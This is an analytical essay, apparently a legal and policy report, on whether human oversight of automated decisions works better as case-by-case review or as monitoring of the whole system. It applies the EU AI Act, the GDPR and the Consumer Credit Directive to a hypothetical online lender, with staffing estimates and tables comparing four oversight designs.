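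Some of Green's evidence supports individual review. Staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. In air passenger screening, individual review caught most of the software's false hits.

A review of more than a hundred studies helps explain the mixed picture. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) report in *Humanwashing* that the review, by Vaccaro and others, found that people and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better than the people and improved it where the AI was not. Adding reviewers to software that outperforms them may therefore make decisions worse, but so could removing reviewers who know more than the software.

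Reviewers are probably most useful when they can get information the software did not have, as when an official checks a passenger's identity against another record. A loan officer who sees only the software's score and recommendation has no such information.

Employers can also prevent reviewers from doing their job. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers were officially allowed to override it, but the EDPS reports that they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's robodebt scheme, performance targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices they processed, not for checking whether the debts existed.

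Individual review may still work, but these failures show that a company has to pay for enough time, protect staff who disagree with the software and test whether reviewers catch its errors. The EDPS also suggests that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should treat the system as if it were running on its own. The EDPS does not claim to interpret the law in the paper, but its advice fits the case law on token human involvement.

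Testing reviewers is harder when nobody knows the right answer. A researcher can compare a doctor's estimate with the true percentage of tumour cells, but has no such figure for who deserved a job. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that oversight under Article 14 must also protect fundamental rights, so checking accuracy is not enough. They conclude that expert testimony seems, for now, to be the only workable way to prove that automation bias affected a decision or that an oversight arrangement is prone to it.

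### What the totals reveal

As with the pay rises checked for parity, totals can reveal faults that even an excellent case reviewer would miss. Suppose 60,000 people apply to the lender each day, including 6,000 immigrants who are just as creditworthy as the other applicants, and the software refuses 71% of the immigrants but only 66% of everyone else.

A reviewer who reads 160 applications a day will see about sixteen from immigrants. On average, the software will have refused 11.4 of them instead of 10.6, which is too small a difference to notice. Someone who compares refusal rates across all the day's applications will see a gap of five percentage points. Chance alone would rarely move the rate for 6,000 people by much more than one point, so the gap needs an explanation.

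Under these assumptions, the software refuses about 300 immigrants a day who would have got a loan if it had treated them like everyone else. It refuses 4,260 immigrants a day in total, and the lender cannot tell from the figures which 300 they are, so it would have to reopen all 4,260 files to look for them. At three minutes a file, that would take 27 people a day. Only the monitoring gives the lender a reason to do this, but someone would still have to review the files before any of the 300 could get a loan.

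Real groups of applicants also differ in income, debts and other relevant ways, so a gap in refusal rates does not by itself prove discrimination. To check for discrimination, the lender has to compare similar applicants from different groups, so it needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. Leaving nationality out of the scoring model may be sensible, but the people monitoring it still need a way to check how it affects applicants of different nationalities.

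Overseers also have to decide what counts as fair. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether a deployer's overseer has to accept the interpretation of fairness that the provider built into the system. An employer might want to hire men and women at equal rates, while the provider tested only whether the software was equally accurate for both. Whether the monitoring team found the system fair could then depend on whose definition it used.

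*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) recommends dividing oversight into at least three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI-generated report on one patient's scan. A safety officer or developer would review results across many patients to see whether the tool was becoming less accurate. Compliance staff would check that the hospital was meeting its legal and contractual duties, and could require changes to the tool.

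The layers depend on each other. If the radiologist reports three strange errors in a week, the safety officer can look for the same fault in thousands of other scans. The hospital could then stop using the tool for the patients it serves badly, which the radiologist could not do by correcting one report at a time. Gaube and colleagues developed this framework from discussions among specialists and tried it on four example uses, but they have not tested whether it prevents more harm than other arrangements.

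Random samples can show how often the system makes mistakes, but they work poorly for small groups. If 200 of the lender's 40,000 daily refusals concern applicants with a rare type of pension, a 2% sample will contain about four of them. Even a serious fault in how the software processes that pension could go unnoticed for weeks. The EDPS therefore recommends samples that represent different groups, with closer scrutiny of high-risk and low-confidence cases.

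### Overseers get tired too

People who watch a whole system have many of the same weaknesses as people who review files. Gaube and colleagues note that humans are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. Important signals may also arrive late or be spread across several systems. An organisation with a control room and a dashboard can therefore believe it has more control than it does.

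Baum and Laux add that overseers have to stay alert without the involvement of making decisions themselves. Overseers may also come to judge situations the way the system does. In one example, an intensive care doctor has worked with an early-warning tool for so long that its predictions have shaped the doctor's sense of which patients are in danger. The doctor may then be less able to notice a danger that the tool was never designed to detect.

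Adding a second person does not always help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. The EDPS recommends having a second person check critical decisions, and describes a version in which two people assess the case at the same time without knowing each other's answers. This should at least stop the second person from copying the first.

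Airport security software tests screeners' attention by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage at unpredictable moments, then tells them whether they spotted the weapons. The EDPS thinks other overseers could benefit from similar exercises.

A lender could test both kinds of oversight by giving its reviewers some files in which the refusal was plainly wrong and showing its monitoring team a simulated jump in refusals. If reviewers caught only 30% of the planted errors, their approval of the other files would mean little. The simulation would measure how long the monitoring team took to notice the jump. Neither test would cover subtle errors that nobody thought to plant, but both would give better evidence of whether the oversight works than a written procedure does.

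### The missing comparison

None of these studies directly compares the two approaches. A direct comparison would require giving similar decisions to case reviewers and system overseers, then measuring how much harm each group prevented. The Joint Research Centre's experiment comes closest, but it combined a change to the system with individual choice.

A fair comparison would also need to give both groups the same resources. Reviewing all 40,000 refusals takes 250 people. If the lender instead has five people watching a dashboard, the reviewers might do better only because there are more of them. It would be more useful to compare how much harm those 250 people would prevent by reading every refusal with how much they would prevent by investigating suspicious patterns, testing the software and answering complaints.

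The result would depend on what the researchers counted. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that measure, fixing a fault that affects 300 people a day looks much better than spotting one unusual case. But it may not seem better to the person who is still refused a loan because nobody spotted their unusual case.

### The argument for overseeing the system

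Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared overseer outside the decision process may protect people better than someone who must approve every decision but does so without real judgement. One reason they give is that a person whose approval keeps the process moving is part of it, and may find it hard to question the process as a whole. For example, a recruiter who has to clear 500 applications by Friday is poorly placed to ask whether the company should be using the software.

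Where one person has to do both jobs, Baum and Laux suggest having someone independent at another level of the organisation review the patterns, and showing the first person where their decisions differ from an outside benchmark. Their argument is plausible, but it is conceptual and they offer no data. They also compare a good overseer with a bad reviewer. A good reviewer might still do better than an overseer who only checks a dashboard briefly twice a day.

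Green goes further and wants to replace human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main way to regulate government algorithms. A public body would first have to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm. If it planned to rely on reviewers, it would need experimental evidence that they could do the job, ideally from tests with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the system. The public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve the plan before the system was used. Green models this on a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

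Green's institutional oversight is mostly about deciding whether to adopt a system, though Green also wants agencies to keep checking how staff use it. This differs from having a supervisor monitor a dashboard. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement about a specific output, so the critique applies to individual review and does not show that monitoring works.

Green would let software make most decisions only where they need little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, perhaps with people supervising. Where decisions need a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, Green would have people decide alone. In the cases between, people would decide by default, and an algorithm would help them only if tests showed that it improved their decisions. For a court that uses a poor risk tool, this approach could involve more human judgement than a rule that only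 requires a judge to look at the score.

The proposal is harder to apply to a private lender, which has no city council to approve its software. A regulator could perhaps approve it instead, but would need enough staff to test the lender's claims. Public approval also does little to help someone with an unusual problem. A council might reasonably approve a system that is right 99% of the time, but a woman whose file contains her sister's debt would still need somebody to correct the file.

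At least one proposal for institutional control would still let individuals bring challenges. The EDPS describes Laux's idea of "institutionalised distrust", which assumes that overseers will sometimes be biased or make mistakes. Organisations would limit how long overseers stay in their roles, involve several people in oversight and publish the results of tests. People could also take these organisations to court to defend their rights.

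### Does fairness to the individual need a person in every case?

The right to contest a decision requires someone the applicant can reach who has the authority and enough information to change the result, but it does not require a person to be involved in every case. An earlier human review can even make a challenge harder, because it can remove the right to an explanation, as in the Uber litigation.

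Green doubts that this kind of review helps much, because it comes late and reviewers are unlikely to judge an algorithm's output any better at that stage. The second reason is weaker, because most of the experiments test people who have the same information as the software, while someone who contests a refusal can supply a new fact, such as proof that a debt belongs to someone else.

Individual justice is a stronger reason for involving a person. Green cites Binns (2020) for the view that it requires human judgement where a decision involves ethical questions and a person's particular context. This does not apply to every decision. In the parking-permit example, a person has to judge each claim of hardship, but software can check an address.

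Loan applications fall between those examples. Most may be routine, but a few involve facts that the form doesn't cover, such as an applicant's upcoming return from maternity leave. A lender could have the software send unusual cases to staff, but the EDPS warns that the software may not detect when a case is beyond its abilities, and may not hand the case over even when it is very uncertain.

Applicants could instead flag their own unusual circumstances. The lender might ask on the form whether anything important about their situation is missing, and send the application to a person before deciding if the answer is yes. If 5% of the 60,000 daily applicants answered yes, staff would have 3,000 files to read each day. At three minutes each, that would take nineteen people, compared with 375 to read every application. Some people would not realise that their situation was unusual, so the lender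 would still need to reconsider refusals afterwards. But applicants who answered yes would not have to be wrongly refused before a person looked at their case.

Being able to contact a person is enough only if that person can still prevent the harm. For irreversible decisions, such as removing a student from an exam, individual justice and the right to contest both require a person to act before the decision takes effect, even if the decision involves no moral judgement.

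Dignity is the most direct argument for involving a person in every decision, because it applies even when the system makes no mistakes. Green notes research in which people found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. Someone might accept that a bank's refusal was accurate and still object that nobody there had thought about them. Wilson and colleagues note that Eggert raised dignity as a problem for "meaningful human control" of lethal weapons, and they see the same problem in areas such as healthcare and finance.

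It is less clear what dignity requires in practice. If it requires a human to take responsibility for a serious decision about another person, an appeal afterwards is not enough. Giving people someone they can reach may be sufficient if dignity means being able to speak and receive a proper answer. A reviewer who clicks through a decision in ten seconds does very little to meet either requirement. Some applicants might also prefer an automatic answer to explaining their debts to a stranger.

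Requiring a human decision-maker is easiest to justify in cases like those of air passengers and platform workers, and harder to justify for every request to raise a credit limit slightly. People's feeling of being dehumanised deserves attention, but surveys of it are not enough to determine which decisions the law should reserve for humans.

Green cites Huq (2020) for the view that giving individuals a general right to a human decision may be inadvisable. The research on reviewers gives this view some support. If a lender's software predicts repayment better than its staff do, sending every application to staff could lead to more wrongful refusals and bring back biases that the lender had removed from the software.

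The objection is weaker against a right that covers only particular decisions. Green treats Huq's doubt and Binns's argument as compatible. A law could let software handle routine credit decisions while requiring a person to decide hardship claims, such as one from a carer who cannot find anywhere to park, because accuracy in predicting repayment does not help determine what a town owes that carer.

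## How would a high-volume lender fare under both laws?

An online lender can probably let software decide loan applications under EU law if a team monitors the software and staff promptly review refusals when applicants ask. This depends on an exception in Article 22 of the GDPR, and a regulator might dispute that it applies. Having a person review every refusal before it goes out avoids that dispute for refusals, but requires about twenty times as many reviewers if only 5% of refused applicants would have asked for a review. Reviewing every refusal in advance also doesn't satisfy the EU's new consumer credit rules, which let applicants request a review even if a person made the first decision.

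### The lender and its workload

Suppose an online lender offers personal loans of €1,000 to €20,000. Its model decides 20,000 applications a day, each within seconds, and refuses 6,000 of them. The lender built the model and uses it, so it is both provider and deployer under the AI Act. It is also the controller under the GDPR.

All these figures are illustrative, including the twenty minutes per review. Earlier examples used three minutes, but twenty gives a loan officer time to check documents and perhaps phone the applicant.

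| What staff review | Cases a day | Hours a day | Reviewers on eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every application | 20,000 | 6,667 | 833 |
| Every refusal | 6,000 | 2,000 | 250 |
| Requests from half of those refused | 3,000 | 1,000 | 125 |
| Requests from 5% of those refused | 300 | 100 | 12 or 13 |
| A 2% spot check of refusals | 120 | 40 | 5 |

If the lender operates seven days a week and its staff work five, it needs 40% more people in each row. For example, it needs 350 people to review all refusals.

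### Which rules apply

The AI Act lists evaluating people's creditworthiness and establishing their credit scores as high-risk uses, except when the system is used to detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give scoring for consumer loans as an example, even if the score only supports a decision. Article 6(3) of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts some listed systems that perform minor tasks, but never one that profiles people. Having staff approve each refusal would not change the classification.

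The draft guidelines leave some lending outside the high-risk category. They don't count "leisure/travel loans" as an essential service, so a model that scores only holiday loans might not be high-risk. But the provider would have to prove to the authorities that the model has no other intended use, and this lender's model also scores ordinary consumer loans. A separate model that only sets interest rates is also outside the category, but a single system that scores applicants and sets their rates is inside it.

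The draft guidelines' exception for fraud detection has no equivalent in Article 22 of the GDPR. Suppose a separate tool blocks 400 of the 6,000 refused applications because the payslips appear to be forged. Under the guidelines, this tool is not high-risk credit scoring if its main purpose is detecting fraud, even if the lender also uses its output to assess creditworthiness. But an honest applicant whose payslip has an unusual layout still loses the loan, so under Article 22 the lender needs to treat these refusals like the others.

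Each refusal is a significant decision under the GDPR, but the status of the 14,000 approvals is less clear. A loan agreement creates legal obligations, so approving one arguably has legal effects, and an applicant may have good reason to object if the lender offers €5,000 instead of €15,000.

Only the GDPR and the credit rules bind the lender now, because Article 14 does not apply until December 2027. According to EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the transitional rule for older systems also covers models built in-house. If the lender's model is already running by December 2027, Article 14 will apply only once the lender significantly changes the model's design.

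### The Consumer Credit Directive

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) covers loans of up to €100,000, according to Elvinger Hoss' *Enhanced consumer protection in loans and distance financial services contracts*. Member states had to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023).

Austria's new consumer credit act took effect on that date. It also covers "buy now, pay later" offers, according to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), a statement from the country's retail association, Handelsverband. Other countries are late. In October, the Commission gave Spain two months to bring its law into line, Qué! reported in *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026). Borrowers in countries without a national law have to rely mainly on the GDPR for now.

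In the adopted text, the right to human intervention in Article 18(8) applies where the creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". Article 18(8) omits the word "solely", which limits Article 22 of the GDPR, so it also covers partly automated assessments. If a loan officer refuses a loan after weighing a computer-generated score against the applicant's bank statements, Article 18(8) applies even though Article 22 may not.

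The wording might even cover a spreadsheet that divides an applicant's debts by their income. A lender could argue that this calculation is too minor to count, but Article 18(8) contains no threshold, and Recital 56 says that the right exists "whenever" the assessment involves automated processing.

Human intervention under Article 18(8) consists of three rights. The applicant can:

- obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
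- express their point of view;
- request a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan.

Unlike drivers under the Uber ruling, a loan applicant keeps the right to an explanation even if a person has meaningfully reviewed the case. Article 86 of the AI Act therefore adds little for consumer loans.

Under Article 18(9), the lender must inform applicants of a refusal without delay. Where applicable, it must also tell them that it used automated processing, that they have a right to "human assessment", and how to contest the decision. The words "human assessment" matter because Article 18(8) refers only to a review "by the creditor", which a lender might otherwise try to satisfy by running the model again.

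Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos del consumidor*, doubts that these safeguards will help consumers much. The text gives some support for this view, since Article 18 sets no deadline for the review and no qualifications for the reviewer. Recital 56 adds that a review need not lead to a loan, which is reasonable but makes it easy for an indifferent reviewer to uphold a refusal.

Other parts of Article 18 restrict the model. The assessment may not use information from social networks or sensitive data such as health data, and it may not rely only on the applicant's credit history. The lender may grant a loan only if the assessment indicates that the applicant is likely to repay it as agreed. Human reviewers can't make up for a model that breaks these rules.

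Under Recital 53, creditors should check each consumer's creditworthiness "individually". Because the directive expressly regulates automated assessments, this more naturally means that the lender must consider each applicant's own finances than that a person must read every file.

### Four ways to organise the oversight

The lender is considering four designs. The first has a monitoring team and a stop function. The second adds a spot check of 2% of refusals before they go out. The third adds review on request to the first design. In the fourth, a person reviews every refusal before the lender sends it, but nobody monitors the model as a whole.

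"Not met" in the human involvement column means that the decisions are solely automated, so the lender needs an exception and must provide safeguards. It does not by itself mean that the lender is breaking the law. The AI Act column shows how each design would fare once Article 14 applies.

| Design | AI Act oversight | GDPR human involvement | GDPR safeguards | Credit law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
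| Monitoring and a stop function | **Arguable.** The team can halt the model but cannot reverse a single refusal. | **Not met.** Nobody considers the applicant's file. | **Not met.** Applicants cannot get a person to reconsider. | **Not met.** Applicants cannot obtain a review. |
| The same with a 2% spot check | **Arguable.** Staff can reverse a refusal only if it is in the sample. | **Not met** for 5,880 of the 6,000 refusals. | **Not met.** Applicants cannot ask to be in the sample. | **Not met.** The sample does not respond to requests. |
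| Monitoring, a stop function and review on request | **Met**, if staff can reverse any refusal and use complaints to find faults. | **Not met.** The review comes after the decision. | **Met**, if an exception applies and the review is genuine and prompt. | **Met**, if the lender also explains its assessments and tells applicants their rights. |
| Review of every refusal before it is sent | **Arguable.** Staff can change any refusal, but nobody monitors approvals or overall patterns. | **Met** for refusals, if the reviewers really decide. Approvals remain automated. | **Arguable.** Refusals no longer require them, but approvals may. | **Not met.** Applicants can still request a review and an explanation. |

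### Monitoring, with or without spot checks

Under the first design, the team might notice that the refusal rate has jumped from 30% to 45% and halt the model. The design's weak point under Article 14 is the separate ability to override a particular output. The lender could argue that this ability is not "appropriate and proportionate" for a system that makes 20,000 decisions a day. But a function that lets staff reopen one application takes little work to build, and the lender controls the software, so the lender would struggle to justify leaving it out.

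The spot check takes five people and strengthens the lender's case under Article 14, because staff see real files. The same five people could instead answer 120 requests a day. That would be enough if no more than 2% of refused applicants asked for a review, and it would bring the lender much closer to meeting both the GDPR safeguards and the credit rules. But the lender would lose its random sample, which is the best way to find errors that applicants don't notice. At this scale, it can easily afford both, with five people for the sample and thirteen for the requests, or eighteen in total.

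### Review on request

If the lender offers human review only on request, software makes the decisions and the lender relies on a GDPR exception, most likely the one for decisions necessary to enter into a contract. Relying on this exception is the weakest part of the design, because a regulator may ask why people can't review at least the refusals.

If a reviewer costs €30 an hour, a twenty-minute review costs €10. Reviewing all 6,000 refusals would then cost €60,000 a day, or a little over €4 for each of the 14,000 loans the lender approves. A company that lends up to €20,000 at a time would struggle to argue that this is impossible. A "buy now, pay later" company that finances a €60 pair of shoes has a better argument, since €4 may be more than it earns on the purchase.

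The lender can reply that advance review would delay decisions and that people might predict repayment less accurately than the model. It would need evidence for the claim about accuracy, such as a test in which loan officers and the model assess the same applications. The speed argument is weaker if the lender advertises instant decisions but few applicants need them.

The lender might also invoke a different GDPR exception by arguing that the Consumer Credit Directive authorises automated decisions. This argument is doubtful because the directive's Article 18(8) gives applicants rights when a lender uses automated processing but doesn't expressly permit decisions by software alone, and recital 56 leaves the GDPR's rules intact.

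If the contract exception fails and the lender asks for explicit consent instead, it needs 25 reviewers for every 3% of applicants who decline.

The lender also has to explain its refusals. In 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for refusing to give a customer comprehensible reasons why its automated system had rejected their credit card application, according to *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines*, a notice on the city's website. A team of thirteen reviewers would therefore help little unless at least one of them could find out why the model refused an applicant.

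Software can help with the workload. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system that manages complaints about loan decisions is not high-risk credit scoring unless it also evaluates creditworthiness. It could collect missing payslips and put urgent cases first, such as an applicant who has to pay a rental deposit by Friday, but a person would still have to reconsider the loan.

Approved applicants may also request a review, because Article 18(8) is not limited to refusals. If 1% of the 14,000 people approved each day did so, perhaps because they wanted a larger loan, the lender would need about six more reviewers.

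### Review of every refusal

In the fourth design, each of the 250 reviewers handles 24 files a day, which is a realistic workload for careful review. But under SCHUFA, the score may still count as the decision if the reviewers rely on it to confirm nearly every refusal. The lender would then still need an exception, despite paying 250 reviewers.

The reviewers also never see approvals, so all 250 could do their jobs well and still not notice if the model started approving loans for people who can't afford to repay them. The directive requires the lender to prevent such lending. Adding the monitoring team and stop function from the first design would largely solve this problem and would probably satisfy Article 14.

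The lender still needs people to answer requests. If 5% of applicants whose refusals the reviewers confirmed asked for another review, the lender would need up to thirteen more people. It would be wise to assign each request to someone who did not handle the original refusal, although Article 18 does not explicitly require this.

### If half of the refused applicants ask

An estimate that 5% of refused applicants would request a human assessment could be far too low. The lender now has to tell them about their right to one, and a consumer organisation or an AI assistant could make a request almost effortless. If half of refused applicants asked, the lender would receive 3,000 requests a day and need 125 reviewers.

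With enough staff, the entries in the table would stay the same. With only thirteen reviewers handling 312 cases a day, the backlog would grow by 2,688 cases a day. By the end of the fourth day, the newest applicants would wait more than a month, the GDPR's normal time limit for responding. By the end of the eleventh day, the wait would exceed three months, the longest extension the GDPR allows. Review on request would then no longer meet the GDPR safeguards, even though the lender's written procedure had not changed.

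The thirteen reviewers could keep up only by spending about two minutes on each case, which would probably make many of their reviews token.

More requests could also weaken the lender's case for relying on the contract exception. The lender would find it harder to argue that people cannot practically review 6,000 refusals when they already review 3,000 of them afterwards.

Contested cases may take longer than twenty minutes, because applicants send new evidence that someone has to check. At forty minutes each, 3,000 requests would take 250 people, the same number needed to review every refusal in advance. The lender would then save no labour by waiting for complaints, and the 3,000 people who did not complain would get no review.
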